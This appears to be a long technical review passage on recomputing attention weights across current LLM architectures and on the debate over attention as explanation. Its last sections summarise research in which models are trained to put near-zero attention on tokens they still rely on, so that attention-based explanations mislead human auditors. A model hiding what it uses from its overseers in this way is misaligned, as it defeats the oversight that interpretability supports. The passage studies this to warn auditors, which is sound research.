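*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the model's weights. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with the product $AB$ of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros, and chooses the nonzero entries to keep $hAB$ close to $hW$ for typical inputs $h$. Each column of $A$ and the corresponding row of $B$ then form a unit that a researcher can switch off separately. In GPT-2 Small, the team replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices this way. Small errors accumulated from layer to layer, so they had to retrain the nonzero entries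 afterwards.

Yan and colleagues judge such a replacement mainly by how much worse it predicts the next token, and they compare circuits from different methods only if the prediction losses are within 0.001 of each other. Two models with nearly the same loss can still distribute their attention differently. Queries and keys computed from the factors $AB$ give the replacement model's exact attention weights, but these may differ from the original model's, so they need to be checked against the original's eager weights like any other reconstruction.

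## Model designs that change the calculation

The calculation described so far fits Llama, and a program written for Llama will often run on other open models without an error. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the code of Hugging Face's transformers library. Of the 48 text-generating architectures added in 2025, 39 reuse at least two of their three main building blocks from other architectures, usually Llama. Part of this overlap comes from how the library's developers write code. A model's code may differ from Llama's by only a few lines, but those lines often change the attention weights.

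### Normalised queries and keys

Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, normalises each head's queries and keys after the projections. Türkoğlu shows that this takes two added lines and two changed ones in the library. The query becomes

$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{\lVert q_i\rVert^2/d_k + \epsilon}} \odot g_Q,$$

where $g_Q$ is a learned vector, $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ multiplication component by component. Keys go through the same step with their own learned vector. In the original version, from *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020), each score was the cosine of the angle between query and key. Developers normalise mainly to keep scores from growing during training, and OLMo 3 and Gemma 4 do it too.

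A hook on the projections captures the vectors before normalisation. Suppose two keys point in the same direction, the evidence key is twice as long as the other, and the raw scores are 4 and 2. The recomputed evidence mass is then 0.88, but normalisation makes the keys identical, so the true mass is 0.50.

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, distinguish the effects of query and key vector length. A longer query multiplies every score in its row, which usually concentrates the weights on fewer tokens. A longer key changes one token's score for every query. A recomputation that leaves out the query's normalisation therefore preserves the order of the weights in a row, while one that leaves out the key's can change it. Tao and colleagues also swapped key lengths between sequences just before attention. This raised the prediction loss of a small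 standard model by 0.188, but that of a model with normalisation by only 0.00012. The normalised model therefore barely uses the key lengths that a faulty recomputation would put back.

The normalisation has to come before the rotation because $g_Q$ can multiply the two components of a rotating pair by different numbers. The division alone would give the same result in either order, since rotation preserves length. Qwen3 also dropped the biases on the projections, so code written for Qwen2 needs that change too. Calling the model's own normalisation function is safer than rewriting it, since Gemma's code stores the learned vector in a different form from Llama's.

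### Capped and rescaled scores

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes a model that passes each attention score through a smooth cap before the softmax:

$$s'_{ij} = 50\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{s_{ij}}{50}\right).$$

The cap hardly changes small scores. Scores of 5 and 3 become 4.98 and 3.00, and the weights move by about 0.001. Scores of 40 and 38 become 33.2 and 32.1, so the token with the lower score gets a weight of 0.24, but a recomputation without the cap would give it 0.12. The cap never changes the order of the scores, so a rank correlation within a row can't show that a recomputation left it out. Gemma 2 also caps the final next-token scores at 30, but that doesn't affect attention.

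Other models multiply the scores by a factor beyond the usual $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b handle long inputs with YaRN, which changes the rotary frequencies and rescales the scores. NVIDIA's code for these models sets the softmax scale to the standard value and stores the YaRN factor separately, so someone who reads only the scale will miss the factor. In Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-int4-g64-AutoRound / modeling_gpt_oss.py*, code for a compressed version of the smaller model, the factor multiplies the cosines and sines of the rotation. This multiplies both the query and the key by the factor, and therefore the score by its square.

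The code extends the context 32-fold, for which YaRN's usual formula gives a factor of $1 + 0.1\ln 32 = 1.35$, or 1.81 when squared. If one token's true score is 2 higher than another's, its weight should be 7.4 times as large, but leaving out the squared factor gives a ratio of 3.0. Calling the model's own rotation function also avoids this mistake.

A temperature that depends on length is harder to notice. In the published code for Meta's Llama 4, layers without rotary embedding multiply the query at position $i$, counting from zero, by

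$$\tau_i = 1 + 0.1\,\ln\!\left(1 + \left\lfloor \frac{i+1}{8192} \right\rfloor\right).$$

This factor is exactly 1 for the first 8,191 positions, so you can't detect its omission by comparing recomputed weights with eager weights on a short input. At position 32,767 it is 1.16, which turns a score difference of 5 between two tokens into 5.8 and makes the ratio of their attention weights 2.2 times what a recomputation without the factor would give.

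Eager attention may compute its weights with a different formula from the fused run. GPT-2 in Hugging Face's library has optional settings that change the scale of the scores, one of which divides them by the layer's number. The SDPA and FlashAttention versions silently ignored such settings, according to the description of a code correction reproduced by SemanticDiff. With division by layer number turned on, two scores in the twelfth layer that should have been 1 and 0 would have stayed at 12 and 0, giving the first token a weight of 0.999994 instead of 0.73. A recomputation could have matched the eager weights perfectly and still have been wrong about the fused run. The developers added a test that compares the eager and fused versions.

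### Windows, rotation and position biases

In a layer with a sliding window of $w$ tokens, the query at position $i$ can attend only to positions $i-w+1$ to $i$. Many current models interleave such layers with full layers, which can attend to the whole context, and some apply rotary embedding differently in the two kinds of layer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five windowed layers for each full one in all but the smallest model. The 31-billion-parameter version has 50 windowed layers and 10 full ones, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026). *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a model from Meta, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describe three windowed layers with rotary embedding followed by one full layer without it. *ZGCM-1* (2026) presents a model for mathematics and search with a much shorter window.

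| Model | Window | Full layers | Rotation in windowed layers | Rotation in full layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 18 of 36 | all pairs | all pairs |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,024 | 10 of 60 | all pairs, base 10,000 | a quarter of pairs, base 1,000,000 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | 13 of 52 | all pairs, base 500,000 | none |
| ZGCM-1 | 128 | 5 of 32 | a third of each head | a third of each head |

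If a recomputation ignores the sliding window, it gives weight to tokens outside the window and too little to those inside. At position 10,000 in Gemma 4, with all scores equal, each token in the window has a true weight of 1/1,024, but the faulty calculation gives it about a tenth of that.

Attention windows also limit the average evidence mass, even when the calculation is correct. If the evidence is more than 1,024 tokens before the query, its mass is zero in 50 of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B. The average over all heads and layers therefore can't exceed 0.17, even if every head in the full layers attends only to the evidence. Moving the evidence from 900 to 1,100 tokens away can lower the average sharply without any change in the full layers. The studies described earlier that average over every layer would need to report windowed and full layers separately on such a model.

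The full layers of Muse Glimmer and Trinity don't rotate keys, so rotating them when recomputing attention is the opposite of the earlier mistake of leaving out a rotation. Two identical keys should get equal weights in these layers, whatever their distance. In the example with one pair and a key three positions away, an unwanted rotation reduces that key's weight from 0.5 to 0.004.

Gemma 4's partial rotation has a trap of its own. A head in a full layer has 512 components, or 256 pairs, of which 64 rotate. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains that the code pairs each component with the one 256 places later, and *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) adds that the frequencies follow from the full head size. The slowest rotating pair therefore turns by

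$$(10^6)^{-126/512} = 0.033$$

radians per token. A programmer who treats the 128 rotating components as a small head of their own would divide by 128 in the exponent and get 0.0000012. At a distance of 100 tokens, that pair should have turned by 3.3 radians but would hardly have moved.

Head sizes can also vary by layer. In Gemma 4 31B, the windowed layers have 16 key heads of 256 components, and the full layers have four of 512. Code that uses 256 everywhere can run on a full layer without an error, but it splits each head in half.

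Some older models add a position bias to the score instead of rotating queries and keys. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, uses ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j),$$

with a fixed slope $m$ for each head. For a head with slope 1/16, leaving out the penalty makes the weight of a token 32 positions away 7.4 times too large relative to that of the query's own position. At 64 positions it is 55 times too large.

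### A learned term in the denominator

Standard softmax makes every head distribute a total weight of one, even when nothing in the input is relevant to it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head in these models has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets it pay no attention to any token. With this sink logit $\beta$, the weight becomes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{\beta} + \sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}.$$

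If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0 and the sink logit is 2, the softmax denominator is $7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11$. The tokens' weights are 0.245 and 0.090, which add up to 0.335, and the rest goes to no token. A standard softmax leaves out the sink's 7.39 and gives 0.731 and 0.269, about three times the correct weights.

All recomputed weights in the row are too large by the same factor, so their correlation with the true weights is exactly 1. But the factor differs between queries. If the same tokens have scores of 5 and 4 for another query, the true weights are 0.705 and 0.259, close to the standard softmax. If the first token is the evidence, its true mass is 0.245 for one query and 0.705 for the other, but a recomputation without the sink logit gives 0.731 for both. A study comparing evidence mass across query positions would miss nearly all of the difference.

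*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the sink term $\beta$ is the same for every input. The weights therefore depend on the absolute level of the scores. Leaving out the key bias changes the weights even in a model without rotation, because the bias shifts the tokens' scores but not $\beta$.

Hugging Face's code for gpt-oss appends the sink logit to the row of scores, takes the softmax and drops the extra column. The eager weights it returns therefore add up to less than one. A researcher who takes this for a fault and rescales the rows will bring back the error. Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the library's documentation page, says that the model can't use SDPA because of the sink logits. With Flex Attention, another fused implementation, the library corrects the result afterwards from the log-sum-exp. If $L_i$ is the log-sum-exp of the token scores alone and $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$ the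 ordinary softmax weight, then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\tilde\alpha_{ij}}{1 + e^{\beta - L_i}}.$$

In the example, $L_i$ is 1.313, and dividing 0.731 by $1 + e^{0.687}$ again gives 0.245. A researcher who repeats a fused call with values of 1 for evidence tokens and 0 for the others needs to apply the same correction afterwards, unless the repeated call includes the sink logit.

MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* compares the scalar in gpt-oss with an extra sink token at the start of the input. That token has its own key, so its score can vary with the query, and a standard recomputation includes it like any other position. The scalar is easy to overlook in a recomputation because it has no position. It also doesn't remove ordinary attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still attends heavily to the first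 token, particularly in its middle layers.

Muse Glimmer, Trinity and the windowed layers of ZGCM-1 have another way to let a head contribute little: they multiply its output by an input-dependent gate after the head has summed the weighted value vectors. The attention weights still sum to one, and a standard recomputation gives them correctly. But the captured input to $W_O$ already includes the gate, so even correct weights will fail the comparison with the layer's output unless the researcher also applies the gate.

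### Compressed and selected keys

DeepSeek-V3 doesn't compute each head's keys directly from the residual stream. Ma (2026), in *A Training-Memory Regression in MLA Sequence Parallelism*, sets out the calculation, known as multi-head latent attention. The model first compresses the vector at position $j$ into a latent vector $c_j$ of 512 components, which all 128 heads share. Each head expands the normalised latent into a key of 128 components. A separate key of 64 components, also common to all heads, carries the rotation. The score adds the two products:

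$$s_{ij} = \frac{(q_i^{C})^\top W_K^{C} c_j + (q_i^{R})^\top k_j^{R}}{\sqrt{192}},$$

where $C$ marks the content part, $R$ the rotated part, and $c_j$ is the latent after normalisation. Leaving out the second product removes all direct information about position from the score. Dividing by $\sqrt{128}$, as if the content part were the whole key, makes every score 22% too large.

The full keys may not be in memory, because some software generates text by applying the expansion matrix to the query instead and taking the dot product of $(W_K^{C})^\top q_i^{C}$ with $c_j$. The result is the same, so a researcher can recompute the weights from the latents. For 32,768 tokens in 32-bit numbers, one layer's latents and rotated keys take 72 MiB, while expanded keys for every head take 3 GiB. Expanding the keys is safe if there is enough memory. In Ma's tests, rebuilding each head's keys and values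 from the latents gave output identical to the standard method's on a single device, and within 0.001 of it when several devices shared the work.

DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a selection step. A small scoring network picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the softmax runs over those alone:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r \in T_i} e^{s_{ir}}} \quad \text{for } j \in T_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

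where $T_i$ is the selected set. If the network passes over the evidence, the evidence mass is zero, however high the evidence would have scored. If it selects the evidence, a recomputation over all tokens underestimates the mass. Suppose that such a recomputation gives 0.50 to the evidence and 0.20 to tokens that the model didn't select. The true mass is $0.50/0.80$, or 0.625.

The researcher has to record $T_i$ during the run because the attention scores don't determine it. The network selects every token when the input is 2,048 tokens or shorter, so a test on short inputs can't show whether the recomputation handles selection correctly.

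### Layers without attention weights

Hybrid models replace many of their attention layers with layers that have no softmax. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe Kimi K3, an open model with 93 layers. Only 24 of them use softmax attention, in a gated and compressed form without position encoding. The other 69 use linear attention. They keep a matrix of fixed size, the recurrent state, which they update at every token and read in place of the earlier tokens' keys and values. In the simplified layer that Rizwan and colleagues trained for their own experiments, the state $S_t$ and output $o_t$ at position $t$ are

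$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = (S_t^\top q_t) \odot g_t,$$

where $a_t$ sets how quickly each row of the state fades and $g_t$ is an output gate. Writing out the sum shows how much of each earlier value vector reaches the output:

$$o_t = g_t \odot \sum_{j \le t} \Big(q_t^\top \mathrm{Diag}\big(a_{j+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_t\big)\, k_j\Big)\, v_j.$$

The number in the large brackets serves as an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the numbers for all positions needn't sum to one. Adding them up over the evidence therefore doesn't give a fraction of a total, and positive and negative terms can cancel. Kimi K3's own linear layers also change what the state already holds when a new token arrives, so an early token's contribution depends on the keys that follow it.

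In a model that mixes softmax and linear attention layers, evidence mass covers only the softmax layers, which are 24 of 93 in Kimi K3. A linear layer can carry a fact from the evidence to a later position, where a softmax head can read it without giving the evidence tokens any weight. A low evidence mass is therefore a weaker sign that the model ignored the evidence than it would be if every layer used softmax. Attention blocking also misses this route, because setting softmax weights to zero leaves the linear layers untouched. Changing the evidence in the prompt affects what both kinds of layer carry.

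Rizwan and colleagues trained four models that differed only in how they combined information across tokens and layers. Attention to the first token and the effect of a fact's position on recall changed independently across these models, which also suggests caution about inferring what a model remembers from its softmax layers alone. The models had only about a million parameters each, so the result may not hold for large ones.

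### Tracing an error to its cause

The pattern of an error, across rows, distances and layers, often narrows down which step is missing.

| Symptom | Likely causes |
| --- | --- |
| the model's own eager rows sum to less than one | a sink logit, which is correct behaviour |
| rows computed from the kernel's $L$ don't sum to one | a sink logit included in $L$, or wrong scores |
| all weights in a row are too large by one factor, which varies between rows | sink logit left out |
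| errors grow with distance | position bias left out, or wrong rotary frequencies |
| errors occur in alternate layers only, or in every fourth or sixth | one window, rotation or head size applied to all layers |
| errors appear only beyond a certain input length | window, length-dependent temperature or key selection left out |
| the order of weights is right, but rows are too flat or too sharp | wrong scale, or cap or query normalisation left out |
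| the order is wrong even at short distances | key normalisation left out, or key heads in the wrong order |
| weights match the eager ones, but the layer's output doesn't | output gate left out, or wrong value vectors |

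## The dispute over attention as explanation

Recomputed attention weights can match the model's own exactly and still not measure which tokens the model uses. In a series of papers between 2019 and 2022, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used small recurrent classifiers, so only some of the results apply to attention on evidence tokens in a current language model.

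### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. If a judge relies on a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe something false about why the model made that forecast.

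People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with human ratings or human labels. This advice is relevant to evidence mass because people usually decide which tokens count as evidence.

They also warn against judging an explanation by how much it helps its users. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's decisions. Similarly, evidence mass could predict whether an answer is correct without measuring what the model used to produce it.

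### Jain and Wallace's argument

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that researchers should not treat attention weights as explanations. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. Different weights should also lead to a different prediction. If they don't, they are just as plausible an explanation as the original weights.
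3. In recurrent models, neither condition holds consistently.

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions, so its internal state at each word also reflects the surrounding words. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. For comparison, they trained a model with what they call an average encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer.

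"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out removes the word, runs the model again and records the change in output. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.30 means that 65% of word pairs have the same order in both rankings, compared with 50% by chance.

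| Task | LSTM: attention and gradient | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Average encoder: attention and gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB film reviews, negative class | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| baseball or hockey posts, baseball class | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| diabetes in hospital records, positive class | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

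Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words, whose largely arbitrary ranking could lower $\tau$. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That agreement was higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores by more than 0.2 on average, on every dataset except one of sentence pairs. The much higher figures for the average encoder suggest that the LSTM causes the low agreement, because it mixes words together before they reach the attention layer, and the researcher then assigns each attention weight to a single word.

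To test the second condition, they randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, leaving the LSTM's states unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small even though one word had held much of the attention. For instance, the model gave one negative film review a score of 0.01, and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In the film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones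 highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 with both.

Such weights exist because, in a model with one output, the prediction depends on the attention weights only through the sum $\sum_t \alpha_t g_t$, where $g_t$ is the score that the final layer would give to the state at word $t$ alone. Suppose that three words have scores of 3, 1 and −1. Putting all the attention on the second word gives a total of 1, and so does splitting it equally between the first and third. The predictions are identical, although the divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.69.

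The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those records are nearly certain signs of the disease, so the model can't reach the same prediction without them.

### Removing items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer, which is easier than identifying the important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted ratings from reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Some models attended to words, and others attended to whole sentences in their final attention layer.

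Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention measures importance. But the two effects were often almost equal even when the weights differed by 0.4, and removing the top item left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases.

They then removed items in descending order of attention until the decision flipped. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random order, an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and an order based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but it needed more than the gradient-based orders. In 10 of the 16 models that had an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the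 attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was.

For several combinations of model, dataset and ranking, at least half of the texts also kept their label until nearly every item was gone. This is weaker evidence against attention than it seems, because a text may have no small decisive set for any ranking to identify. Suppose a recurrent encoder has spread the signal so widely that each of a text's 200 states favours the label "sport". Because the remaining weights always sum to one and the final layer is linear, the weighted average of the remaining states will also favour "sport", and the label can't change until the last state is gone. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence, since it shows that smaller sets often did exist and that ranking by attention failed to identify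 them.

Serrano and Smith tested whether the encoder was responsible by replacing the recurrent network with one that mixed each word only with its near neighbours. Decisions then flipped after far fewer removals, especially in the models that attended to words. With no encoder at all, they flipped after fewer still, and attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. In the encoder-free model for Amazon reviews, 0.5% to 12.4% of texts, depending on the ranking, needed more than half their words removed. Like Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders, this suggests that attention is a better guide to importance when the vectors it weighs still correspond to separate words.

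### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted that attention correlates poorly with other importance measures, but raised two objections to the experiments with alternative attention weights.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that attention weights depend on the model that produces them, because training shapes the attention layer together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from that layer and searched for new ones separately for each text. They didn't show that any trained model would produce such weights, let alone consistently across a dataset.

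Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation doesn't refute the first, because researchers use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". A film review in the IMDB data averages 179 words, and a binary classifier reduces the weights on those words to a single score. Unsurprisingly, many combinations of weights give the same result, but the model still computed one of them.

They proposed four tests to replace the search for alternative weights, and tried them on LSTM classifiers like Jain and Wallace's.

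The simplest test replaces the learned attention weights with equal weights on every word and retrains the model. If the retrained model does just as well, the learned weights weren't contributing much, and there is little point in asking what they explain. On two news datasets, F1, a measure of accuracy on the positive class that runs from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.004 and 0.008. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets as unsuitable for the debate. Attention mattered most on the diabetes dataset, where F1 fell by 0.069.

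"Attention is not not Explanation" also tests how much attention weights vary by chance, by comparing eight models that differed only in their random starting point. The weights were fairly stable on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but varied a great deal on hospital records of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records less remarkable.

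They also trained an adversary, a complete model that learns to copy the original model's predictions while attending differently. For each text its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far apart their predictions are, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary has far less freedom than a search that starts afresh each time.

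In one diagnostic test, a small network processes each word without context and combines the results using attention weights from another model. If those weights identify informative words, they should improve this network's predictions too.

| F1 | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
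| LSTM, adversary with divergence above 0.4 | 0.775 | 0.942 | 0.823 | 0.906 |
| word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| word-by-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| word-by-word network, weights from ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| word-by-word network, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

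The results from the trained adversaries partly support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, an adversary with a divergence of 0.615, near the maximum, still had an F1 of 0.905. On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, lower than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that a model can often learn quite different attention without losing accuracy, but that searching text by text had made this look easier than it is.

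The diagnostic test counts in favour of attention. On every dataset, weights from the ordinary LSTM helped the small network more than weights it learned itself, while weights from an adversary usually did much worse. So ordinary attention weights aren't arbitrary. But the test measures whether the weights identify words useful for the task, not whether the LSTM depended on those words. The adversary's weights may also have done worse because its LSTM can attend to an uninformative word whose state contains information from elsewhere in the text. The small network receives only the word itself, so the same weights would be useless to it even if they accurately described which states the adversary used.

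Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention works as an explanation depends on what people want from one. They think attention can still provide a plausible rationale, but that anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from it should hesitate.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace part of the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace assume that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning was similar, so an explanation that changes while the decision stays the same must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's use of adversarial models relies more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. That assumption is doubtful, and if the adversarial model reaches the same predictions by a different route, both models' attention weights could be faithful, each to its own model.

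Reading attention maps as explanations requires a third assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. Evidence mass depends on the same assumption because it adds up the weights of separate tokens. If a clause and its exception matter only in combination, the sum of their weights cannot represent that.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, since an explanation simplifies what the model does. They therefore think it unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples, and propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. On that view, the diabetes results and the results for hockey and baseball posts needn't conflict, because attention may be more faithful in one case than in the other.

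### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, avoided the objection that no real model had produced the alternative weights. They trained models to put almost no attention on tokens that the models needed. During training they added a penalty to the usual loss,

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - m),$$

where $m$ is the total attention weight on a chosen set of tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If those tokens are the evidence, $m$ is exactly the evidence mass. For models with several heads, they penalised either the average over heads or the head with the highest mass.

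They used tasks on which models can't do well without the chosen tokens. In one, the model had to identify the gender of the person in a biography, and the labels depended only on the pronouns. In another, it had to judge the sentiment of a film review with an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, and the chosen tokens were the whole review. The models included a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a transformer encoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. In BERT, they stopped the chosen tokens and the rest of the text from exchanging information, so that only a special classification token could read both, and penalised that token's attention to the chosen tokens.

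| Model and task | Accuracy without the tokens | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention mass | With penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$): accuracy, attention mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, gender | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, below 0.000001% |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, below 0.001% |
| LSTM, sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
| BERT, sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, below 0.01% |

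The BERT rows use attention averaged over heads. Checking the single head with the most attention wouldn't have helped an auditor, because penalising that head worked too. Its attention mass on the film review fell from 96.2% to below 0.01%, and the model's accuracy was 90.7%.

The penalised BERT is the hardest case for evidence mass as a measure of use. It must still rely on the review, since nothing else in the input indicates the sentiment, but its evidence mass is close to zero. Better measurement wouldn't solve the problem, because the attention weights are the ones the model actually computes and the evidence tokens are correctly labelled.

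Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which models used pronouns while giving them little attention. In the LSTM, information about the pronouns had already spread to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the remaining attention to the pronouns to zero, the model still got more than 99% of the biographies right. A simpler model, which couldn't pass information between words before the attention layer, dropped to about 50% in the same test. It had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights. A token with a weight of 0.008 can contribute as much as one with a weight of 0.8 if its vector is 100 times as long. The researchers didn't establish which of the two methods BERT used.

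The method also worked on models that generate sequences. In one task a recurrent model had to swap each pair of neighbouring words, so the researchers knew which input word each output word depended on. A strong penalty reduced attention to that word from 94.5% to 0.03%, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. Without attention the model reached 96.4%. The method worked less well when the task was to copy a sequence, where accuracy fell to 92.9% when attention to the relevant word was near zero. Depending on the random starting point of the run, attention either shifted by one or two positions or went entirely to the first position.

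To see whether the altered attention could mislead people, Pruthi and colleagues showed it to three graduate students. The students read biographies with words highlighted according to attention, and saw an LSTM's prediction of whether each person was a physician or a surgeon. The model relied partly on gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, but none when they saw attention from the penalised model, which was about as accurate and still relied on gender. They rated the penalised model's highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for how well it captured the reasons for the predictions, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention. The highlighting was plausible because the penalty left attention on other relevant words, such as "medicine". Attention from a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, mainly because most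 of it fell on a single uninformative word.

Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these results don't show how often a normal model uses evidence to which it gives little attention. They do show that a low evidence mass doesn't prove the model ignored a passage, particularly if whoever trained it had a reason to hide what it uses. A more accurate model also doesn't necessarily have a higher evidence mass. On sentiment, the penalised BERT was 30 percentage points more accurate than the penalised LSTM but had less attention on the review.

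### Attention weights have no sign

Softmax weights are never negative, so a high weight on a passage can mean that the passage supported the answer or counted against it. If a contract sets a deadline and an amendment cancels that deadline, a model may attend strongly to the amendment because it makes the original date a less likely answer. Adding the two clauses' weights would treat them as the same kind of contribution.

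Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They found the input item $x^*$ with the highest attention weight, removed or masked it, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}.$$

If the most attended item supported the answer, removing it should lower confidence and make $\Delta C$ positive. A negative $\Delta C$ counts as a violation, because it means the item had been lowering confidence in the answer. The results are averaged over three ways of removing the item: deleting it, replacing it with a mask, and setting its attention weight to zero.

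| How items are ranked | Yelp reviews | AG News topics | Questions about images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| weight × size of gradient, without its sign | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A rate of 0.50 would mean that the most attended item was as likely to count against the answer as for it. Attention does better, but on questions about images the most attended item still reduced the model's confidence in 40% of cases. The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes with the attention weight. It can be positive or negative, and multiplying the weight by it nearly eliminated the violations. This success is partly built into the test, because weight times gradient is a first estimate of how much the output would change if the weight went to zero, and setting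 the weight to zero is one of the three interventions that the test averages.

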